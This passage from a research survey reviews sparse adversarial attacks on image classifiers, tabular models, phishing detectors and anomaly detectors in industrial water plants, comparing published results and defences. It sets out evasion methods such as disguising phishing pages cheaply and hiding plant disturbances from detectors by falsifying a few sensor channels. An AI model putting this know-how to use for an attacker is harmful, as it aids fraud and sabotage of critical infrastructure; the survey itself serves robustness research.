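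In a small demonstration on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, BruSLeAttack produced the chosen wrong label for every image by changing 250 pixels and using at most 5,000 queries. Sparse-RS failed on four of the images. The service returned only some of its scores, and those were not probabilities, but the gap between the scores for the top label and the target label was enough to guide the attack.

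### Searching for small changes as well as few

Sparse-RS always uses its full pixel budget and extreme colours, so its changes can be easy to see. Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, try to make the perturbation smaller during the search. Their attack, SA-MOO, compares two candidates as follows:

- If only one fools the model, that one wins.
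- If both fool the model, the one with the smaller L2 distance wins.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

Each colour value can move fully up, move fully down or stay the same, so reducing the L2 distance also reduces the number of changed values. On an ImageNet ResNet, with 5,000 queries and an initial budget of 150 pixels, SA-MOO succeeded on 97.6% of images and changed 131 pixels on average. A version of Sparse-RS with the same comparison rule succeeded on 96.9% and changed 134. The average L2 distance differed more, at 39 for SA-MOO and 59 for the adapted Sparse-RS. SA-MOO is therefore more useful to an attacker who wants to avoid notice than to one who has access to fewer pixels.

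Changing whole regions can save many more queries. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le) divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides random sets of patches to find which matter most, and then alters those. On an ImageNet network, it caused a wrong answer for 99.6% of images with an average of 72 queries, compared with 383 for the next most efficient attack in the comparison. But SPARC limits the L1 and L2 size of the perturbation, not the number of pixels changed, so these results don't apply to an attacker who can change only a few inputs. *STROKE* (2026) applies a similar idea to sparse attacks by searching over structured occlusions instead of scattered pixels.

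### Attacks that see only the label

If the model returns only a label, the attacker can't tell whether a failed attempt came close. Label-only sparse attacks therefore start with an image the model gets wrong, such as a very noisy copy of the original. Targeted attacks start with an image from the target class. Both kinds then restore as much of the original as they can while the model still gives the wrong label.

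Pointwise does this greedily, restoring one value at a time and undoing the change if the label becomes correct. SparseEvo, which Vo and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps several candidate masks that record which pixels still come from the starting image. It combines masks, restores a few more pixels at random and keeps the result if it still fools the model and is closer to the original than the worst candidate.

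*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores colour values in groups. Large groups save queries early, when most changes are unnecessary, but later they are more likely to include a change that the attack needs. After each batch of up to 32 queries, a reinforcement-learning program sets the size of the next groups and the order in which to test them.

The table compares the three attacks on the same networks. Each cell gives the median number of colour values changed, calculated from the reported percentages, followed by the success rate. An attack counts as successful if it changes at most 5% of the colour values on CIFAR-10 or 1% on ImageNet.

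| Test and query budget | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer, 200 | 18 (91%) | 66 (85%) | 10 (93%) |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer, 500 | 18 (96%) | 66 (86%) | 8 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 1,000 | 1,298 (0%) | 65 (90%) | 267 (24%) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 2,000 | 687 (11%) | 56 (95%) | 26 (99%) |
| ImageNet, any wrong answer, 5,000 | 241 (80%) | 346 (87.5%) | 60 (99.5%) |
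| ImageNet, targeted, 10,000 | 112,354 (0%) | 4,140 (20%) | 1,746 (45.5%) |
| ImageNet, targeted, 20,000 | 98,807 (0%) | 1,054 (71.5%) | 512 (88.5%) |

The best attack depends on the query budget. In the targeted CIFAR-10 test, RLGPA was far behind SparseEvo after 1,000 queries but ahead after 2,000. RLGPA's advantage also depends on whether changes are counted in colour values or pixels. SparseEvo changes whole pixels, so its 56 colour values amount to about 19 pixels, while RLGPA's 26 values could be spread over up to 26 pixels.

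Reinforcement learning may not be the main reason for RLGPA's results. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test, a fixed rule based on the success of earlier restorations left a median of 25.5 changed values, compared with 24.5 for the learned strategy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Forming new groups as the attack progressed mattered much more, since the median rose to 128 without it.

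White-box attacks still need fewer changes. On the same CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero changed a median of four colour values to cause any wrong answer and 11 to cause a chosen one. RLGPA, which uses only the model's labels, needed eight and 26, so this restriction roughly doubled the number of changes.

### When queries are risky

Vo and colleagues point out that a service could detect a long series of nearly identical queries as fraud and block the attack. Some queries may also be riskier than others. For example, a spammer's test account might be closed after too many flagged messages, while messages that pass attract no attention.

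*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) adapts label-only attacks to queries with different costs. An attacker looking for the boundary normally halves the remaining range with each query, so about half the queries land on the risky side. If those queries cost more, it can be better to test points closer to the safe side, even though the search is slower. The method balances the two kinds of query instead of only avoiding the higher-cost ones, and the paper reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings. The method isn't specific to sparse attacks, but the same reasoning applies to a spammer who can change only a few words.

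A model's owner can also make the answers less informative. Returning only labels rules out Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) instead alters the scores at random, and it outperformed other randomised defences against BruSLeAttack. Evidence on another defence, which adds random noise, is mixed. When BruSLeAttack changed 100 pixels, the noise raised the accuracy of Vo and colleagues' ImageNet network from 1.0% to 42.6%. But SA-MOO's success rate on a ResNet fell only from 97.6% to 97.2%. SA-MOO started with 150 pixels, though, and the two studies may also have used different amounts of noise.

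### Surrogate models

An attacker who can't query the model, as is often the case with a plant's attack detector, can develop the attack on a substitute model, usually called a surrogate. The attacker won't know whether the attack works on the real model until they use it. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) looks for ways to make sparse attacks developed on one model work better on others.

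Croce and colleagues compared surrogates with queries on a particularly difficult task. The attacker had to design a single 50 × 50 pixel patch, covering about 5% of the picture, that would make a VGG network assign almost any image to a chosen class. Patches designed on a ResNet surrogate succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, while those designed with 100,000 queries to the VGG network succeeded 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the search method.

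Attacks on single images are easier, but a surrogate can still be a poor guide to the target model, as in Suciu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits. Sparse attacks may be especially sensitive to differences between models because they change only a few inputs, and a surrogate may rank the wrong ones highest.

Even what an attacker learns from the real model may stop being useful once the model is retrained, a question Lowd and Meek raise about spam filters. They also leave open how much an attacker could learn by watching a system's decisions without submitting any inputs.

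## Tabular data: mixed feature types, validity rules and unequal costs

Attacks on images treat the inputs as similar numbers that can each change freely, but this assumption fails for tabular data in several ways. For example, changing two fields of a loan application can produce an impossible record, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, while changing twenty pixels of a photograph always leaves a valid image.

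### Where the image assumptions fail

Features in a table can be continuous values, whole numbers or categories with no order, such as a network protocol. Neural networks usually receive a category as one-hot columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 for the actual value and a 0 for the others. A gradient step might set the column for the protocol TCP to 0.5, which describes no real connection. One-hot columns also distort the L0 count, because changing one categorical feature changes two columns.

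Features also differ in scale. One may be the length of a web address, such as 112 characters, and another a yes-or-no value, so a step size that suits one is useless for the other.

Many features depend on one another. For example, if 100% of the links on a web page are empty, the share that lead to other sites must be 0%. The attacker also can't change some features at all, such as how long ago a domain was registered.

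Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that the L0 count is the best measure of an attack on data other than images. Their reason, in addition to the mismatched scales that Hammoudeh and Lowd noted, is that it is more useful to know which features an attacker can change than how far the attacker could change all of them.

Standard attacks on tabular data rarely change only a few features. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks designed for images on four models and eleven datasets. On the eight all-numeric datasets, PGD and the simpler related attacks FGSM and BIM typically changed 80% to 100% of the features.

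Two of the other datasets, Adult (census records) and COMPAS (criminal-justice records), consist mostly of one-hot columns. Against neural networks, FGSM and BIM changed most of the numerical features in these datasets but at most 1% of the categorical columns, while PGD changed about half of the categorical columns. He et al. attribute the difference to PGD's projection step. PGD's random starting point seems a more likely cause, because BIM takes much the same steps without one. Random noise added to a zero is negative half the time, and clipping then returns the value to zero, so about half of the columns would stay changed by chance rather than because PGD chose them.

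### CaFA: learning the rules and attacking within them

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) designed an attack on neural networks that aims to produce feasible examples. It learns the table's rules from data, perturbs an input to mislead the model, reduces the number of changed features and then corrects any rule violations.

The designers of a dataset usually know each feature's type and range, but not how the features depend on one another. CaFA learns these dependencies as denial constraints, which are rules that forbid a combination of conditions on a pair of rows. In a bank's marketing data, for example, a customer the bank has never contacted before can't have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. CaFA uses a program called FastADC to search the training data for combinations that occur in at most 1% of pairs. Without this tolerance, one malformed record could eliminate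 a useful rule.

CaFA ranks the rules and keeps 5,000 of them. It applies a rule about pairs of rows to a single altered row by comparing that row with a training row that fits the rule well.

**Attacking with TabPGD.** This version of PGD respects each feature's type and scale:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current row.
2. Move each numerical feature by a fixed fraction of its range, and round the whole-number features.
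3. For each categorical feature, add up the gradients from all the steps so far and switch to the value with the largest total.
4. Clip each numerical feature to its valid range and to within 1/30 of that range from its original value.
5. Stop if the model is wrong. Otherwise repeat, up to 100 times.

The limit of 1/30 doesn't apply to categories, which can switch to any value.

TabPGD may alter many features slightly. CaFA adapts Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack to change fewer features, replacing its L2 attack with TabPGD. CaFA also divides each feature's estimated contribution by the feature's range, and restores one feature to its original value per round for up to 30 rounds.

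If the altered row still breaks a mined rule, CaFA tries to repair it with Z3, a solver that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. CaFA lets Z3 change as few features as a repair requires, up to half of them, starting with those whose current values satisfy the fewest rules. This step doesn't take the model into account, so a repair can undo the attack.

### How often CaFA succeeds

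The table shows feasible success rates on ordinary neural networks. An attack counts as a success only if the model misclassifies the altered row and the row obeys all the mined rules. The last column covers successful attacks by the full version of CaFA.

| Dataset | Features | Best of the other attacks | CaFA without feature reduction | Full CaFA | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 10 | 43.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 3.1 |
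| Bank marketing | 11 | 14.1% | 28.4% | 27.3% | 4.1 |
| Adult | 13 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 32.4% | 3.2 |

With feature reduction, CaFA changed about two fewer features per attack on all three datasets, and its success fell only a little on two of them. Ben-Tov and colleagues say that CaFA changes 15% to 30% of the features on average, but the figures in the table give 25% to 37%. The range before the repair stage was 18% to 26%, so the repairs account for much of the difference.

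Changing fewer features also helps keep a row valid. On the phishing data, 19.3% of TabPGD's attacks succeeded and obeyed the rules before any repair, compared with 47.4% after feature reduction. The original row usually obeys the rules, so an attack that changes fewer of its features is less likely to break one.

The mined rules are imperfect, so these success rates could be too low or too high. On the bank data, only 88.3% of genuine test rows obeyed all the rules, so some of CaFA's failures may be rows that could really exist. The rules also caught only 75.1% of rows that Ben-Tov and colleagues altered to break a known rule, so some successes may be impossible rows.

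To see what an attacker could do in practice, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 recent phishing pages and tried to edit each by hand to match CaFA's altered features. They managed this for up to about 55% of the pages. For one page, they had to make the web address one character longer with one digit fewer, and add an email function, which they hid in code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked. CaFA did no better with the mined rules than with feature reduction alone, because FastADC had missed subtle rules such as those linking the proportions of different kinds of links.

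### Do validity rules make models more robust?

Studies disagree about whether a table's validity rules make models harder to attack. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley and others reported that attacks obeying these rules could cause errors on more than 95% of records. An attacker who controlled only five random features succeeded about half the time. They concluded that such tables were as vulnerable as data without rules.

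A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues came to a different view. They learned rules with Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each one that a genuine row breaks. For example, it could learn from network traffic that the login service SSH runs only over TCP. They chose the least restrictive version to avoid underestimating the attacker.

Up to 82% of the rows that PGD produced broke a learned rule. Repairing the rows with a solver restored 34% of the phishing model's accuracy. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that rules make models more robust.

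This result depends on their scoring, which counted a row as correctly classified if it still broke a rule after the repair. That makes sense if the row can't exist or if the defender checks for broken rules, but a model without such a check might well accept it. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that the solver repaired 60% of PGD's phishing rows and that the model misclassified all of the repaired rows. The improvement would then come entirely from the 40% it did not repair.

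Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with CaFA and rules from the same algorithm. CaFA produced a valid, misclassified row 87.6% of the time, while Sheatsley and colleagues' attacks had reached at most 60.0%. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to TabPGD's handling of different scales and to repairs that change fewer features. On the bank and Adult data, CaFA succeeded 87.8% and 83.2% of the time under these rules.

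But the rules in this comparison were weak. On the bank data, Valiant's algorithm produced 51,000 rules that together caught only 7.9% of the deliberately broken rows. When Ben-Tov and colleagues varied the number of denial constraints instead, CaFA's success on the same data fell from about 78% with a weak set to about 30% with the best one. Part of that drop occurs because the stricter set wrongly rejects some genuine rows, but validity rules can still clearly obstruct an attacker. Sheatsley and colleagues seem to have overestimated how much their learned rules protect a model, though the full set of real rules may protect it more.

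### The cheapest way to disguise a phishing page

CaFA roughly estimates the attacker's effort from the number and size of the changes. Kireev and colleagues assign costs to changes but use a greedy search. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* assigns explicit costs and uses an exact search.

The study uses 11,055 websites with 30 features each. Every feature is −1 if it looks suspicious, 0 if it is neutral and 1 if it looks legitimate, and the attacker can only raise these values. The price of an edit depends on the kind of feature:

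| Kind of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links on the page, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of domain, web traffic | 4 | 8 |

One unit represents a change that takes up to a day, and four units represent several weeks of building up traffic or reputation. The attack treats each possible version of the page as a point on a map, with edits as roads and prices as distances, and finds the shortest path to a version that the model accepts:

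1. Put the original page in a queue with a cost of 0.
2. Take out the version with the lowest cost. If the model accepts it, stop.
3. Otherwise, add every version that is one more edit away, with its total cost.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, ignoring versions that cost more than 18.

Versions leave the queue in order of cost, so the first one that the model accepts gives the minimal evasion cost. The study ran this search on 300 phishing pages that all four of its models had detected.

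| Model | Accuracy without attack | Median minimal evasion cost | Share of edits on the three most-edited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

An attacker with a budget of 18 could make every page evade detection. Raising one surface feature from suspicious to legitimate has a cost of 2, as does raising two surface features by one step each. Attacks on the gradient-boosted model most often changed where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate and where its forms send data. The median cost of evasion was no higher for more accurate models. A greedy search limited to 50 queries did only slightly worse than the exact search, so the attacker doesn't need full knowledge of the model.

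### The cost floor and its limits

The study uses a proof to explain why the models perform so similarly. Let c be the cost of the cheapest allowed edit. Suppose a single edit of cost c is enough to evade a model for a share α of the phishing pages it detects. Then at least a share α of those pages have a minimal evasion cost of at most c. If α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c.

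Each page in the group has a successful attack that costs c, so by definition its minimal evasion cost is at most c. It is also at least c, because every attack needs at least one edit and no edit costs less than c. The group makes up a share α of the pages, which proves the first claim. If α is at least one half, at least half of the minimal costs are at most c, so the median is also at most c.

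The study concludes that no classifier can beat this floor without different features or prices. That conclusion goes further than the proof, because α depends on the classifier. A model could take all 30 features as input without using the surface ones. Edits priced at 1 would then not help the attacker, and every evasion would cost at least 3. Such a model would probably be less accurate, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

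The proof also does not explain the median of 2. With all 30 features, the lowest-cost edit (cost 1) was enough on its own for only 31% of pages. Since that is less than half, the proof sets no limit on the median. The agreement between the four models is an experimental result about this dataset.

The median also depends directly on the costs assigned to features. Doubling the costs of surface features doubled the median to 4, and quadrupling them raised it to 8. The concentration of edits on a few features is less sensitive to these costs. The same three features remained the most edited under all of them, and random cost changes of up to 20% made little difference.

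Making some features impossible to change helped only when the attacker had no easy alternative. The study tested a stricter schedule in which the attacker couldn't make infrastructure features look fully legitimate. With all 30 features, the median stayed at 2 and every page could still evade detection. With a set of eight features that relied more on infrastructure, 17% to 19% of pages could not evade the three tree-based models. However, these models were only about 90% accurate, and the stricter schedule protected no pages when the model was logistic regression.

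The search also assumes that each feature can change independently, so validity rules like those in CaFA could rule out some edits or raise their cost. But an attacker who can add legitimate-looking content to a page has options that the study leaves out. The dataset dates from 2015 and lacks many signals that modern detectors use, so the minimum cost of evading a current detector may be different.

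### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

Three of the four models in the phishing study are tree ensembles, which are common for tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a value is below 5, and each path ends in a leaf with a score. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. Gradients don't help an attacker here, because the total score stays constant between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one.

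Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use an integer program to find the smallest change to an input that makes a tree ensemble misclassify it. The ensemble's output depends only on which side of each split threshold the feature values fall, so the program has one binary variable for each split condition and one variable for each leaf.

For example, take a single tree that flags an input if its score is negative. It first asks whether x₁ is below 5. If so, it asks whether x₁ is below 2, and gives a score of −2 for yes and 1 for no. If x₁ is 5 or more, it asks whether x₂ is below 4, and gives −1 for yes and 2 for no. The original input is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, which scores −2. Let a, b and c equal 1 when the answers to "x₁ < 5", "x₁ < 2" and "x₂ < 4" are yes, and let l₁ to l₄ mark the leaf that the input reaches. The sparsest attack solves:

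minimise (1 − b) + (1 − c)

subject to:

- b ≤ a, because a value below 2 is also below 5
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1, so that the input reaches exactly one leaf
- l₁ + l₂ = a, l₁ ≤ b ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ c ≤ 1 − l₄, so that the leaf matches the answers
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0, so that the tree no longer flags the input

The objective counts changed features, since x₁ has to change if b becomes 0 and x₂ has to change if c becomes 0. The solution moves x₁ to between 2 and 5, which gives a score of 1 with one changed feature. In an ensemble, trees that contain the same split share a variable, and the last condition uses the sum of all the trees' scores.

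The program can also handle unequal costs and validity rules. Multiplying each term of the objective by a cost gives a weighted count, and one more equation can require exactly one of K one-hot columns to be 1. CaFA repairs invalid rows after attacking, whereas this program considers only valid rows. If the solver finds that no solution exists, no attack exists. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) therefore treats it as the strongest white-box attack on tree ensembles.

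The drawback is the running time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any input with a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of m short conditions, into trees. Each condition becomes a tree that scores 1 if the condition holds and −m if it fails. The total is m if all the conditions hold and at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if any fails, so a positive score exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

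The solver found optimal attacks on ordinary ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, but when it attacked an ensemble trained to resist sparse attacks, it was still running after a day. For such cases, Kantchelian and colleagues provide a faster greedy attack that repeatedly changes whichever single feature helps most. They tested both methods on images of handwritten digits, where boosted trees and random forests were easier to evade than the other models they tried, under every measure of distance. Pixels have no validity rules, however, so these results don't show how much such rules would protect a tree ensemble.

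### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are a newer kind of model that needs no training on the user's table. They learn in advance from large numbers of synthetic tables, then classify new rows using some labelled rows that the user supplies, called the context.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two tabular foundation models and seven conventional models. Their attack combines a gradient method with a genetic search and satisfies 9 to 31 validity rules, depending on the dataset. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for some of the models, measured only on the class that the attacker wants to disguise, such as phishing addresses.

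| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |

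The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG. True accuracy under attack may be lower than the table shows, because the genetic search ran for only 100 rounds. On the web addresses, both foundation models lost more than half of their remaining accuracy when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50.

An attacker may not need access to the foundation model itself. On the loan data, rows altered to fool VIME, a conventional neural network, reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did.

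These attacks limit how far an input moves but not how many features change, so they don't show how well a foundation model would resist an attacker who can change only three columns. Djilani and colleagues considered using CaFA, which reduces the number of changed features, but CaFA relies on FastADC, which couldn't process the number of rules in their datasets.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports more favourable results, but on a different problem. Averaged over 49 datasets, TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on clean data and under all eight kinds of corruption tested. The corruptions included misleading rows in the context and distortions of whole features, but not changes aimed at a few values in one row.

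Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested evasion attacks on TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, using network-traffic records. They trained a surrogate on each model's answers, attacked the surrogate and tried the altered rows on the original model. In most settings this worked better than random noise of the same size, so the models were not simply sensitive to any disturbance. The attacker could change every feature and didn't have to follow validity rules, so some altered records may describe traffic that no one could send.

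Nassiri and colleagues' preparation of the data may matter more to an attacker with limited access. They tested how well each feature alone could separate attacks from normal traffic, and removed eight that were more than 97% accurate. One of these, a timing measurement in traffic from internet-connected devices, reached 98.9%. A detector that kept such a feature might rely on it heavily, and an attacker might then evade the detector by changing that one value.

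## Industrial sensors: attackers who control only some channels

Someone who breaks into an industrial plant usually reaches only part of it, whereas a phisher can edit most of a phishing page. Sensors, pumps and valves send readings to local computers called programmable logic controllers, which pass them to a central supervisory system. An attacker who takes over one controller can falsify the readings that pass through it, but not those from the rest of the plant.

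In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) study how much an attacker who controls only some channels can hide. A channel is the stream of readings from one sensor or device. The attacker has already disturbed the physical process, and the disturbance is visible in the sensor readings. To keep the plant's detector from raising an alarm, the attacker changes the readings from some channels.

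### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Plants have few recordings of real attacks, so the detector learns from normal operation alone. Its core is an autoencoder, a neural network that takes in the plant's readings and tries to reproduce them. The network learns how the readings normally move together, so it reproduces normal readings well and unusual ones badly. For n channels, the detector computes:

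average error = (1/n) × Σ (reading i − model's output for channel i)²

The detector raises an alarm when this error, averaged over the last few time steps, exceeds a threshold. Its designers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors on the training data fall below it.

Suppose a plant has four channels, and its detector raises an alarm when the average squared error exceeds 0.01. A disturbance causes errors of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.025 and the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker replaces the first reading with one that is 0.05 from the model's output, the average falls to about 0.003 and the alarm stops. This assumes that the other errors stay the same, but the model uses each reading to reconstruct the others, so a false value on one channel can raise the error on another.

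The attacker tries to lower the model's loss by making a disturbed plant look as predictable as a normal one, whereas someone attacking an image classifier usually tries to raise the loss.

### What the attacker can read and write

Erba and colleagues define three classes of attacker by their readable and writable sets.

| Attacker | Can read | Can write | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | All channels | All channels | Controls the supervisory system |
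| Partially constrained | All channels | k channels | Listens to the whole network but controls one substation |
| Fully constrained | k channels | The same k channels | Has access to one substation only |

An attacker may be able to choose which k channels to control, or may be limited to those connected to one controller. For the first case, Erba and colleagues gave the attack the k channels that it had changed most often when it could write to all of them. They call this the best case for the attacker, but they did not compare all possible sets of k channels, so a better choice may exist.

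They tested three attacks:

- **Replay** sends readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier, normal day. It requires no knowledge of the detector.
- **The iterative attack** is a white-box attack. It finds the channel with the largest error, tries values from that channel's normal range and keeps the best one. It then repeats this with the updated errors until the average falls below the threshold or it runs out of attempts.
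- **The learning-based attack** uses the attacker's own autoencoder, trained on recordings of normal operation. The attacker feeds it the disturbed readings and sends its more normal-looking output to the detector. It makes no queries, because a failed query could raise the alarm.

### Results on two water systems

The BATADAL data come from a simulated water network with 43 channels that report every 15 minutes. The WADI data come from a real test plant in Singapore, with 82 channels that report every second. Both include recordings of deliberate disturbances.

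The table shows recall, the share of time steps during a disturbance that the detector flags. Lower recall means better concealment. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, so the detector already missed 40% and 32% of these time steps, respectively.

| Data and writable channels | Replay | Iterative | Learning-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
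| BATADAL, 25 chosen | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL, 10 chosen | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BATADAL, 4 chosen | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, 2 chosen | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| BATADAL, one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 70 chosen | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 30 chosen | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, 10 chosen | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| WADI, 4 chosen | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
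| WADI, 2 chosen | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| WADI, one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

### Why a partial replay can raise more alarms

When the attacker replays every channel, the detector receives a complete set of readings that the plant really produced, and it flags almost nothing. A partial replay mixes readings from two days. For example, the replayed level of a tank may be rising while an untouched flow meter shows that no water is entering it. This combination is abnormal even though each reading is normal. With 25 replayed channels on BATADAL, the detector flagged 94% of the disturbed time steps, compared with 60% when the attacker hid nothing.

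Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases the number of alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the channels, but their results support a narrower claim. On WADI, replay raised recall above the original 0.68 only in the tests with 15 to 60 channels. It lowered recall to 0.55 with 70 channels (85% of the total) and also gave some concealment with ten or fewer. Erba and colleagues describe the WADI result for one controller as an increase to 0.64, but this is slightly below 0.68.

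On BATADAL, replaying one controller's channels gave a recall of 0.36 and worked better than replaying any of the chosen sets of 2 to 35 channels with legible results. Channels on one controller probably measure the same part of the network, so their replayed values may conflict less with readings from the rest of the plant. The chosen sets were also the ones that suited the iterative attack, so they may be poor choices for replay.

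More access can't make an attacker worse off, because they can leave any channel alone. Someone who can write 30 channels on WADI could replay only four of them and reduce the detector's recall to 0.44 instead of 0.89. The high recall under partial replay therefore reflects a bad use of the 30 channels, since the iterative attack reduced recall to 0.07 with the same 30.

### The fall from 0.68 to 0.12

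In Erba and colleagues' best-known result, recall on WADI fell from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attacker changed 4 of the 82 channels. This figure appears in the tables only for the iterative attack on chosen channels, which requires full knowledge of the detector. With four chosen channels, the learning-based attack reduced recall to 0.27, and the replay attack reduced it to 0.44. The iterative attack was less effective on BATADAL, where changing four of the 43 channels reduced recall to 0.35 and changing eight reduced it to 0.25.

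Being able to choose channels freely may matter less than knowing the detector. On WADI, the iterative attack also reached 0.12 when it could change only one controller's channels, although a controller may handle more than four channels.

Recall counts time steps, which WADI records every second, so a recall of 0.12 doesn't mean that the attacker escapes notice 88% of the time. If the detector flags 12% of the seconds in a ten-minute disturbance, it still produces 72 seconds of alarms. Operators might miss or dismiss them, especially if they are used to false alarms, but recall alone can't show how many disturbances would go entirely unnoticed.

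### Attackers who can't read the whole plant

The learning-based attack was weaker when the attacker could read only one controller's channels. The detector's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 on BATADAL and from 0.36 to 0.45 on WADI. Seeing the rest of the plant helps the attacker choose values that fit it, but the detector still missed more than half of the anomalies when the attacker lacked this view.

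Erba and colleagues say that limiting which channels the attacker can read doesn't affect the other two attacks. This is true of replay but doubtful for the iterative attack, which needs the detector's error on each channel. The detector computes these errors from the readings of the whole plant, so an attacker who couldn't read the other channels would need another way to get them.

The learning-based attack works on more than one type of detector. On BATADAL, Erba and colleagues sent the same altered readings to detectors built on two other neural networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network. With eight writable channels, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.20 on the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.35 on the convolutional network. With four, it fell to 0.38 and 0.50. The attack probably transfers because it imitates the plant's normal behaviour, which all three detectors had learned from the same data.

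### Reaching a protected sensor through its neighbours

An operator might secure a plant's most important sensor so that no attacker can falsify its readings. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) tests whether an attacker can still mislead an anomaly detector about that sensor by changing the readings of other sensors.

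The BETA attack targets detectors that represent the plant as a graph. Each sensor is a node linked to the sensors that behave most like it. The detector predicts each sensor's next reading from its recent readings and those of its neighbours, and flags the sensor if the actual reading is too far from the prediction.

Suppose the protected sensor reads 0.9, the model predicts 0.5 and the detector flags any error above 0.3. The error of 0.4 raises an alarm. If false readings from neighbouring sensors move the prediction to 0.7, the error falls to 0.2 and the alarm stops, even though the protected sensor's reading is still correct. The attacker can also cause a false alarm by moving the prediction away from a normal reading.

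BETA's budget B is the number of sensors the attacker can change. The detector uses the last 100 readings from each sensor, so a budget of five sensors allows changes to 500 numbers. This makes BETA a group-sparse attack, like an attack on patches of an image. BETA also limits each change to a tenth of the sensor's range, so the attacker can't simply push readings to an extreme.

The hard part is choosing the sensors. In a plant with 51 sensors, there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five neighbours for one target, and with 127 sensors there are about 244 million. BETA avoids this search as follows:

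1. Train a surrogate model on the detector's answers for the target sensor.
2. Use an explanation method called GAFExplainer to find the B − 1 links that most influence the surrogate's answer, and list the sensors they connect, leaving out the target.
3. If the list has more than B sensors, keep those with the highest eigenvector centrality. This score is high for a sensor whose neighbours are themselves well connected, so changes to its readings can spread widely.
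4. Run projected gradient descent on the readings of the selected sensors only.

Xaviar and Ardakanian tested BETA on two graph-based detectors, GDN and its extension TopoGDN. They used data from WADI, from a water-treatment test plant called SWaT and from air-quality sensors in Fresno, California. The table shows F1 scores when the attack can change up to five sensors. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine, and a perfect detector scores 1.

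| Detector and data | No attack | Random changes | BETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, air quality (41 sensors) | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GDN, SWaT (51 sensors) | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
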